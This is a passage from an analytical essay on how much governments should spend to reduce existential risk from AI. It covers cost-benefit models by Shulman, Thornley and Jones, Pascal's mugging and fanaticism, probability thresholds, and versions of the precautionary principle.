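The result supports AI spending less than it appears to, because the package could pass the test even if its AI part achieved nothing. AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion of the $320 billion, about 3 percent, and Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk it would provide. Nearly all the rest is for pandemics, where they have a second argument that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. They cannot make the same argument for AI because there has been no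 AI disaster of that kind.

### Why they leave future generations out

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue for preventing extinction because the loss of all later generations would be enormous. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to this argument but think governments should not base policy on it, because many citizens reject its premise and because it would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation for a minute reduction in risk. If a government raised taxes and cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents never leave, as the argument might require, voters would soon remove it from office.

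An argument from the interests of people alive today avoids both problems. Shulman and Thornley add that policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would, because the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure achieves less. Suppose that a serious outbreak has a 10 percent chance of happening and then a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation. The first measure adopted, whichever it is, removes half a percentage point of risk, and the second removes only a quarter of a point. The example is invented, and nobody knows whether real measures against AI risk overlap in this way. If they don't, a longtermist has less reason to accept the compromise,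 but the case for the package based on people alive today is the same.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should persuade their fellow citizens to pay more for the sake of people not yet born, but should not press the government to go beyond what those citizens will support. Citizens may be willing to pay for this, as they already do for wilderness they will never visit. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild.

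### Jones and the Covid comparison

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of measures is worth the cost, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much to spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In response, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), mostly by staying at home and doing less. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

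Jones is reluctant to rely on the comparison because the pandemic was short and few people believe that 4 percent was exactly the right amount. He does not mention that the virus was already killing people when they stayed at home, whereas the AI risk is a forecast. His more general argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most anyone should pay, because it is the value of removing the entire risk.

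To find out how much of it to spend, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period, and spending *x* lowers it to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. Because of the exponential term, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and α sets how fast this effect shrinks. Jones tries one set of baseline values and then runs 10 million simulations, drawing each value at random from a range.

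| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody acts | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one. In the simulations, which ignore future generations, the best amount averages 8.1 percent and is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. Jones therefore concludes that spending at least 1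 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

In a third of the runs of Jones's model, though, the best amount to spend is zero. These are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and nothing else changes, or if money is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

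### A problem with the large figures

Jones's larger results do not fit the formula at the start of this section. In his baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or about $136,000 each at $86,000 of GDP per head, to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, and removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000.

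The problem appears to be the units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but counts ten years of lost consumption as if it were one. A simpler calculation also suggests this. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 percent of a year's GDP, and assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit worth only 30 percent of a year's GDP. If all ten years were counted, the best amount to spend would be zero in the baseline and in more than a third of the simulations.

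This makes the figures of 8 and 16 percent of GDP, and the claim about "most cases", unreliable, but it does not refute the argument that a 1 percent risk of death is worth a great deal to avoid. It is safer to calculate how much risk a budget would have to remove to pay for itself. The next table shows this calculation for 340 million Americans, with a value of $10 million per life and a GDP of $31 trillion, without discounting.

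| Budget | Total over ten years | Risk reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | $10 billion | 0.0003 |
| A third of 1% of GDP a year | $1 trillion | 0.03 |
| 1% of GDP a year | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 |
| Average of Jones's simulations, 8.1% a year | $25 trillion | 0.74 |
| Jones's baseline, 15.8% a year | $49 trillion | 1.44 |

The last line requires removing more risk than the baseline contains. The others depend on which forecast is used. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, or about 0.05 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. AI experts gave 3 percent, or about 0.4 percent per decade. On the superforecasters' figure, the $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it removed less than a hundredth of the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's stricter assumptions, it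 would have to remove about five times as much, which is still very little. A budget of 1 percent of GDP could not pay for itself on the superforecasters' figure, and on the experts' figure it would have to remove nearly a quarter of the risk. Counting benefits to other countries, or protection against disasters short of extinction, would lower the reductions required.

The case for spending a few billion dollars therefore holds for almost any risk estimate that is not tiny, while the case for spending hundreds of billions a year depends on both a fairly high risk and effective ways of reducing it. Jones made a more modest claim in slides from August 2025, calling $100 billion, the second line of the table, "straightforward to justify".

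### Can the value of a life be scaled up?

Agencies measure the value of a statistical life using small, separate risks, such as a roofer's chance of falling. Extinction differs from these risks in two ways, which critics sometimes treat as one.

One is the size of each person's risk. If someone pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the straight-line formula implies that they would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, but hardly anyone has that much. The formula must therefore fail somewhere as the risk grows, and it may already fail at a 1 percent risk, where it implies a payment of $100,000 per person. But the illustration above used a reduction of 1 in 10,000, which is a size researchers often ask about. When a measure removes only a small amount of risk, the formula is being used within the range they have studied, even if the catastrophe would be enormous.

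The other difference is that everyone would die together. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main point that society should invest much more, but doubts that people value avoiding extinction as much as the sum of the values of individual lives. She tests this using US spending on finding and deflecting asteroids. By her rough estimate, this spending has lowered the chance of a national catastrophe over ten years by about 1 in 83,000, for at most $3 billion. That implies a value of only $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. Yet asteroid defence is popular, with only 9 percent of adults in a 2023 survey she cites saying NASA should not do it.

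Low spending on protection does not prove that people place a low value on it, just as someone who buys bread for two dollars might have been willing to pay ten. Chevalier's inference works only if doubling the spending would have doubled the protection, and she notes that the implied value would be higher if it would have bought less than that. She also suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. From a selfish point of view, the objection has little force, because a person who would pay to avoid their own death has no obvious reason to pay less when others would die too. Whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths is a real moral question, but the calculation for people now alive does not depend on the answer.

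### Nobody knows what a dollar buys

The number *r* is the weakest part of all these calculations. Shulman and Thornley assume it, and Jones draws it from as wide a range as he can. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) asked what Jones had assumed about the risk reduction per dollar. The commenter also pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of increasing the risk. If even some of these accusations are right, *r* can be negative, and then the programme is harmful however large the expected loss.

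The usual reply, that uncertainty is no excuse for spending nothing, is fair for small budgets, where a programme can fail most of the time and still be worthwhile. It is much less convincing for a budget of 1 percent of GDP, because the spending's average effect has to be large and nobody has shown that it is.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2002 result from the economics of computer security. Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, and is often far less, because the last bit of vulnerability costs the most to remove. If extinction has a probability of 1 percent, the expected loss is $34 trillion for Americans alone, and the upper limit on spending is about $12.5 trillion, or 4 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The best amount could be far below that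 limit, so the expected loss alone is not enough to set a budget.

*r* also depends on whether there are effective ways to spend the money. During Covid, people knew what staying at home meant and roughly what it cost. Lashkari says in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that the nature of the investment is less clear with AI. Jones ends his slides with open questions about this, such as whether to pay for safety research, slow down, or concentrate on narrow systems for medicine. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk, and infer that cheap opportunities remain. They are probably right about the next few hundred million. But 1 percent of US GDP is more than 3,000 times their figure, and no list of projects on that scale exists. A government could start with a modest programme, measure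 what it achieves, and expand it if the results are good.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what it would gain by doing so. This objection concerns premise 1, so a reader who thinks such a system might leave us alone can use a lower probability and keep the rest of the calculation.

### Other dangers with the same claim

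Jones says that his framework would apply just as well to asteroids or climate change. Critics may see this as a problem, because a country could not afford to spend several percent of GDP on every conceivable catastrophe.

For most of these dangers, the claim fails at *r*. Asteroid defence has done much of its work for less than $3 billion, and more money would not help in proportion. A government can also use the formula to rank the dangers, funding whatever removes the most risk per dollar and stopping when the next measure costs more than it is worth. As people pay for one kind of protection, they have less money left for the next, so their willingness to pay falls. AI gets no special priority under this standard. Shulman and Thornley's own list gives it a thirtieth of the money, behind pandemic measures whose effects are much easier to predict. Lashkari puts US spending on climate change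 at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, so spending 1 percent on AI would not be unprecedented, but climate trends are more predictable and the damage is more concrete.

### Spending and restriction

All these results concern money spent on safety while AI development goes on. Jones explicitly assumes that AI will be developed and considers how much to invest in reducing the risk. He uses a separate model to examine whether to develop it and how fast, weighing the growth that AI might bring against the danger. Shulman and Thornley's package funds research on AI safety and governance but does not limit what companies may build. They even include paying researchers to do other work, to slow a risky technology, among the measures that would place extreme costs on people alive today.

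A citizen who cites these papers in favour of a pause is therefore claiming more than they establish. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $340 billion to Americans whether a pause or a research programme achieved it, but the two have different kinds of cost. A research programme costs what the government spends on it, while the main cost of a pause is what people would have gained from the technology in the meantime, including treatments for disease. That cost might be small for a six-week delay and huge for a ban, and none of the calculations in this section estimates it.

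In practice the two kinds of measure overlap. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect the development of AI. An outside audit costs little in salaries, but it also causes a delay if the company must wait for the result. Spending can also improve safety without slowing development, as when a government hires people to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon.

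Other countries may also respond differently to research funding than to limits on AI. Chevalier expects some free-riding if rich countries pay for research, because everyone benefits from the results. She worries more about costly limits on AI in the United States, which could tempt poorer countries to take greater risks for immediate economic gain. The limits would then remove less risk than intended, so an estimate of *r* for a national restriction has to include how other countries respond.

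## When a probability is too small to count

Critics of the argument about AI risk often distrust multiplying a small probability by a very large loss. They say that if the speaker can make the loss as large as he likes, the multiplication can justify anything, and they call the argument a Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined that name in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a short dialogue, though both men are better known for warning about AI.

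### How the mugger wins

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring him ten times its value the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the man will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal reasonably refuses again, because he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

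The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. He reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible and asks exactly how unlikely the claim is. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). This answer is his mistake, because it covers every promise in advance, and his belief can no longer shrink as the promise grows. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. For a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, the expected gain is

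10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 1 day,

which only equals the price. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the expected gain 100 days. Pascal can find no error in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

Assigning a lower probability would not have protected the mugger's victim, because the mugger can always promise a larger payoff. If the price is *c* and the probability is *p*, any payoff above *c*/*p* makes the deal look good. According to the EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, the mugging differs from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God, because it doesn't need an infinite reward.

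The mugger's remark about fallibility resembles one of Robins's reasons for supporting AI safety, which is that a person who thinks the risk is tiny may be mistaken. This is a fair reason not to set the probability at zero, but it doesn't help decide how far above zero to set it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) moves the scene closer to the AI debate. Its mugger, who sits in a pub and wants a pint, needs no magic because he relies on how good humanity's long-term future might be and on the minute chance that an everyday act affects it.

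### Fanaticism

Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for the view that such bets are worth taking. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the claim that for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some larger finite value *V* such that a chance *ε* of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must accept this, since *V* only has to exceed *v*/*ε*.

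In his example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would buy bed nets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to run computers on an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The chance that the donation brings this about could be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The research still has the higher expected value, and would even if the nets saved a billion people.

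### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Most people want to avoid this conclusion, and the simplest way is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019) defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, but its supporters disagree about where to set the threshold. Kosonen lists three proposals in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's threshold, but allows people to differ within reason.

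Any exact threshold also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare two gambles. The first has a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, with a probability just below the threshold. The second has a chance of creating one good life, with a probability just above it. The probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent, but someone who ignores probabilities below the threshold would never prefer the first gamble. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that such a person stops caring how small an ignored risk is or how bad its outcome would be. A vague threshold may make these results less strange, as Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge, but it gives no guidance in the disputed cases.

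The harder problem is that a large risk can be split into many small ones. Buffon's man may ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today. If he does so every day, he ignores about a 1 in 28 chance of dying within the year. Kosonen makes the same point with a pandemic, which might be likely this century but very unlikely to begin between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 1 in 180 million per hour. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold hour by hour could ignore that risk, and even a 50 percent risk over the same period.

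One repair is to rank all outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. Dividing an outcome by the hour in which it might happen then doesn't change what is ignored. Kosonen thinks this version would probably not ignore extinction, even at a tiny probability, if both better and worse outcomes were likely enough, because extinction would then lie somewhere in the middle of the ranking. But a trader could offer someone who follows the rule a series of choices that leads them to pay for something they could have kept for free.

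### Putting a ceiling on value

The other solution is to keep the small probabilities and limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If Pascal thought that no amount of happiness could be worth more than a million ordinary happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day to him, so he would keep his wallet.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a problem with putting a ceiling on value. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already very close to the ceiling, and a person must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings 10 billion happy years and tails an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. Because of the ceiling, the extra years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can make the first toss the better choice. This result doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since heads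 and tails are equally likely.

A ceiling on the total value of the world would also have the odd consequence that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing if happy civilisations in distant galaxies had already brought the total close to the limit. Wilkinson similarly objects that our choices should not depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor under bad outcomes even less plausible than a ceiling over good ones, because another year of suffering does not seem to matter less when there has already been a great deal of it. The AI argument is about a loss, so this objection applies to it directly.

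### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson thinks these consequences are worse than fanaticism. He doesn't trust the intuition against fanaticism, because people generally handle small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

He also uses an argument that Beckstead and Thomas tell as a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night. Making the whole series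 of trades seems mad, even though each one looked like an improvement.

From this Beckstead and Thomas derive a general result. Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must do at least one of three things:

- It sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability ("timid").
- It gives up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one ("reckless", nearly the same as fanatical).
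- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Thresholds and ceilings make a theory timid, but reckless theories have problems besides the mugging. Under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite good. Given some mild assumptions, a gamble can also be better than every one of its possible results, which makes little sense.

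Wilkinson's answer to Monton depends on repetition. One person may never see a long shot succeed, but many people make such choices, and over enough of them the gains should average out. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows the weakness of this reply with a story in which Satan offers to toss a coin every fifty years. Heads would bring humanity bliss across the galaxies, and tails would bring fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The coin is so biased that heads will almost certainly never come up before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, but the prize is large enough for Pascal to accept every time. Humanity would then almost certainly suffer until the Earth became uninhabitable, because there would be too few tosses for the gains to average out.

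Philosophers still disagree about which drawback to accept. A government can make decisions about AI without waiting for them if the probabilities it faces are not extremely small.

### How AI compares with risks that states already regulate

The US Federal Aviation Administration expects airliner makers to show that any system failure that could destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which it defines as about one in a billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many of the large dams in the western United States, also use numerical targets. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide strikes the Earth about once every 500,000 years. The table compares these figures with the 2022 forecasting tournament's estimates for AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100.

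| Event | Probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A given type of system failure destroys an airliner (design target) | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour |
| A reactor core is damaged (safety target) | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
| A large dam fails (guideline) | 1 in 10,000 | Per dam per year |
| An asteroid at least 1 km wide hits the Earth | About 1 in 500,000 | Per year |
| AI causes human extinction, superforecasters' median | About 1 in 20,000 | Per year |
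| AI causes human extinction, AI experts' median | About 1 in 2,600 | Per year |

The superforecasters' yearly figure for AI is half the target for core damage at a single reactor, but core damage may kill nobody. The asteroid is a closer comparison because an impact of that size could kill a large part of humanity. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects that large, and few people called this a Pascal's mugging. The superforecasters' figure is about 25 times the yearly figure for the asteroid.

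However, the AI figures are judgements that are not based on tests or observations like those of engineers and astronomers. If the superforecasters' estimate is a thousand times too high, which their records cannot rule out, the yearly risk from AI is 1 in 20 million and the asteroid is the greater danger. The comparison is also little help in judging how much people would have to spend or give up to reduce each risk. Looking for asteroids costs little and does not stop anyone from doing anything else.

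The total risk over the period a policy covers is the sensible figure to compare with the philosophers' thresholds. A probability of 1 in 100 is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, and 1 in 1,000 is ten times as high. The charge of Pascal's mugging fails at either probability, and the argument doesn't need to count future generations to make the loss large enough. A critic who still calls the argument a mugging must believe the true probability is far lower, so their disagreement is with premise 1.

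### Where the charge has force

Suppose the critic is right and the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million. Among people now alive, that means 80 expected deaths, too few to justify more than a modest research programme. Counting only living people limits the argument, because the loss cannot exceed 8 billion deaths.

A defender can remove this limit by counting future generations. With a quadrillion future people, the same 1 in 100 million means 10 million expected lives lost, and sweeping measures seem justified again. Someone who expects humanity to settle other planets, or who counts digital minds, can add more zeros. The result then depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined future, as it did on the size of the mugger's promise, and the probability hardly matters. Kosonen replies that the expected number of future people remains very large even without such scenarios, but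 even if that is true, it does not make 1 in 100 million a good basis for policy. At 1 in 100, a person who counts future generations is not falling for a mugging, because the probability is an ordinary one. The open question is how much those people matter morally.

The same objection can be made to the risk reduction, which may be tiny even when the risk is not. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a post about Kosonen's work, estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. That figure is below Buffon's threshold and just above Condorcet's. The $10 billion programme from the cost-benefit calculation would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 340,000, which is below both thresholds. Applying either threshold to the risk reduction would therefore mean rejecting a programme with an effect of that size,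 even though it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Kosonen considers this the best argument for ignoring existential risk because its probability is small, but she has a reply. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a great many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, though together they would probably have stopped it. Similarly, a seat belt is very unlikely to save anyone on a given trip, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and it makes sense to decide about all the trips together. The post denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. A hundred AI measures that each lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 would together lower it by 1 in 1,000, if their effects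 added up. This reasoning would not support a single expensive measure taken on its own.

A very small reduction in risk is also hard to tell from a very small increase. Pascal could have reasoned that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, and the two possibilities would have cancelled out. Likewise, a safety rule with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe does harm overall if it has a slightly larger chance of causing one. Crash records show which effect is larger for seat belts. There are no such records for AI measures, so their supporters have to show in detail how each one would lower the risk.

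## Precaution when the probability is unknown

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, even a rough one. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give a probability of AI catastrophe that a government should trust. If they are right, neither side can say how large the expected loss is, but lawmakers still have to decide. Sanders said he would rather be safe than sorry, and lawyers, economists and philosophers have spent decades trying to turn that saying into a usable rule.

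### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. A roulette player faces risk. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, applies both men's ideas to AI in *We simply do not know*. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

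Uncertainty comes in degrees, and sometimes a rough range is enough to act on. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so officials can adopt the rule without knowing more. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis, and it would work for cheap AI measures if one trusted the probability range of about 0.4 to 10 percent from the surveys and forecasts. He thinks regulators rarely face uncertainty without usable bounds, though he adds that we are living with some cases of it.

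### Weak and strong precaution

Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. In the weaker one, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

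Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a legislator could not reject an audit law merely because nobody has proved that a model can escape human control. Under the strong version, a company would have to show that its model was safe before training it, and nobody yet knows how to show that for a superintelligence.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) called the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible. He later called it trivial because everyone already complies with it, but that seems wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a collection of historical cases in which people used the absence of proof to argue against regulation, and says that proof of the link between asbestos and lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to the reasoning that the Rio text rules out when they hold that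 a state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief, although they also doubt that the restrictions would help.

### A table with three answers

Suppose a government can ban frontier AI, impose safety rules or do nothing, and the technology will turn out either dangerous or safe. The payoffs below are invented, and zero represents life under a ban.

| Choice | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value at a 10% chance of danger |
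|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | −100 | 60 | −100 | 100 | 44 |
| Safety rules | −40 | 45 | −40 | 40 | 36.5 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A government that follows maximin chooses the ban, because the ban's worst result is the least bad. Under minimax regret, the government compares the choices by their largest regret, meaning how much better it could have done if it had known whether AI was dangerous. The largest regret is 60 for a ban, if AI turns out to be safe, and 100 for doing nothing, if AI turns out to be dangerous. It is only 40 for safety rules, so the government chooses safety rules. A government that maximises expected value does nothing if the chance of danger is 10 percent. It would switch to safety rules if the chance were above 20 percent, and to a ban above 53 percent.

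These answers depend on the payoffs. If the losses in the "dangerous" column were ten times as large, minimax regret would also favour the ban, because the regret from safety rules could then reach 400. For losses on the scale of extinction, the two decision rules therefore agree unless the benefits lost to the ban are also enormous.

A government that doesn't know the probabilities might treat danger and safety as equally likely. Safety rules would then narrowly be the best option, with an expected value of 2.5. But if the government listed misuse and loss of control as separate dangers, and gave misuse, loss of control and safety a probability of one third each, the ban would be best. The best option changes only because the list does, so Sunstein is right to call this method arbitrary.

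The table also assumes that the ban works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and a chemical might or might not save it. The chemical also harms animals that drink the water. Someone who follows maximin leaves the lake alone, because the worst result of treating it is a dead lake and sick animals. Similarly, if one country bans frontier AI and others carry on, its worst case is the catastrophe plus the lost benefits, which is worse than the catastrophe alone. A supporter of a national ban therefore can't appeal to maximin without showing that the ban would prevent the catastrophe.

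### Sunstein's objection and his narrower principle

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects mainly to the strong principle, which he argues forbids every option because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but also forbid blocking a model that might help someone develop a vaccine. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is safer than new technology.

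Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, he says, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair answer for asbestos, but it settles less about AI, because people claim that both acting and not acting carry severe dangers.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts a narrower rule, which supports special precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future. He also thinks unknown probabilities should be treated differently from known ones.

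How far such precautions should go depends on when maximin is reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls gave three conditions, and Stephen Gardiner added a fourth:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The threat is realistic.

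In Gardiner's example, a person who picks the first option either receives $100 or is shot, and a person who picks the second either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second if they had no idea of the odds.

Sunstein objects that the condition about gains makes the rule nearly trivial, since nobody disputes a precaution that costs next to nothing. In real disputes the precautions are expensive. A society that faced twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on one of them and have nothing left for very serious dangers that are 90 percent likely. He therefore loosens the condition, arguing that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and caution does not mean extremely large losses. An official can judge these conditions from the size of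 the outcomes alone.

Compulsory safety tests, incident reports and outside inspection probably pass, because a company that spends a few weeks on them gives up little. A permanent ban does not pass if the benefits of AI are anywhere near as large as its supporters expect, and Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. Yet he ends *We simply do not know* by endorsing strong protective measures, with AI among his examples, where catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we take too many precautions, he says, "so be it", which is much easier to accept for a six-week delay than for a ban.

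Attempts to state the principle as a strict rule run into the same problem. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. Yet governments make such trade-offs whenever they permit research on dangerous viruses.

### When the extremes dominate

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) reached a similar conclusion using cost-benefit analysis. His argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, meaning its most extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of human height, the probability falls so quickly that nobody is ten metres tall. In a fat tail, it falls much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Weitzman showed that having few observations makes the tail fatter, because people are then unsure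 of both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary, so they cannot treat extreme outcomes as practically impossible.

Suppose that a disaster of size *y* reduces consumption to *e*^(−*y*) of its normal level. On a common assumption in economics, an extra dollar is then worth *e*^(η*y*) times as much as usual, where η measures people's aversion to risk. If the probability of such a disaster falls in proportion to *y*^(−*k*), as it can in a fat tail, its contribution to the expected value of that dollar is proportional to

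*e*^(η*y*) × *y*^(−*k*).

This eventually grows without limit as *y* increases, because an exponential grows faster than any power. The expected value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite, so society should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in a disaster. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. With the thin tail of a bell curve, the probability would fall faster than the dollar's value rises, and the expected value would be finite.

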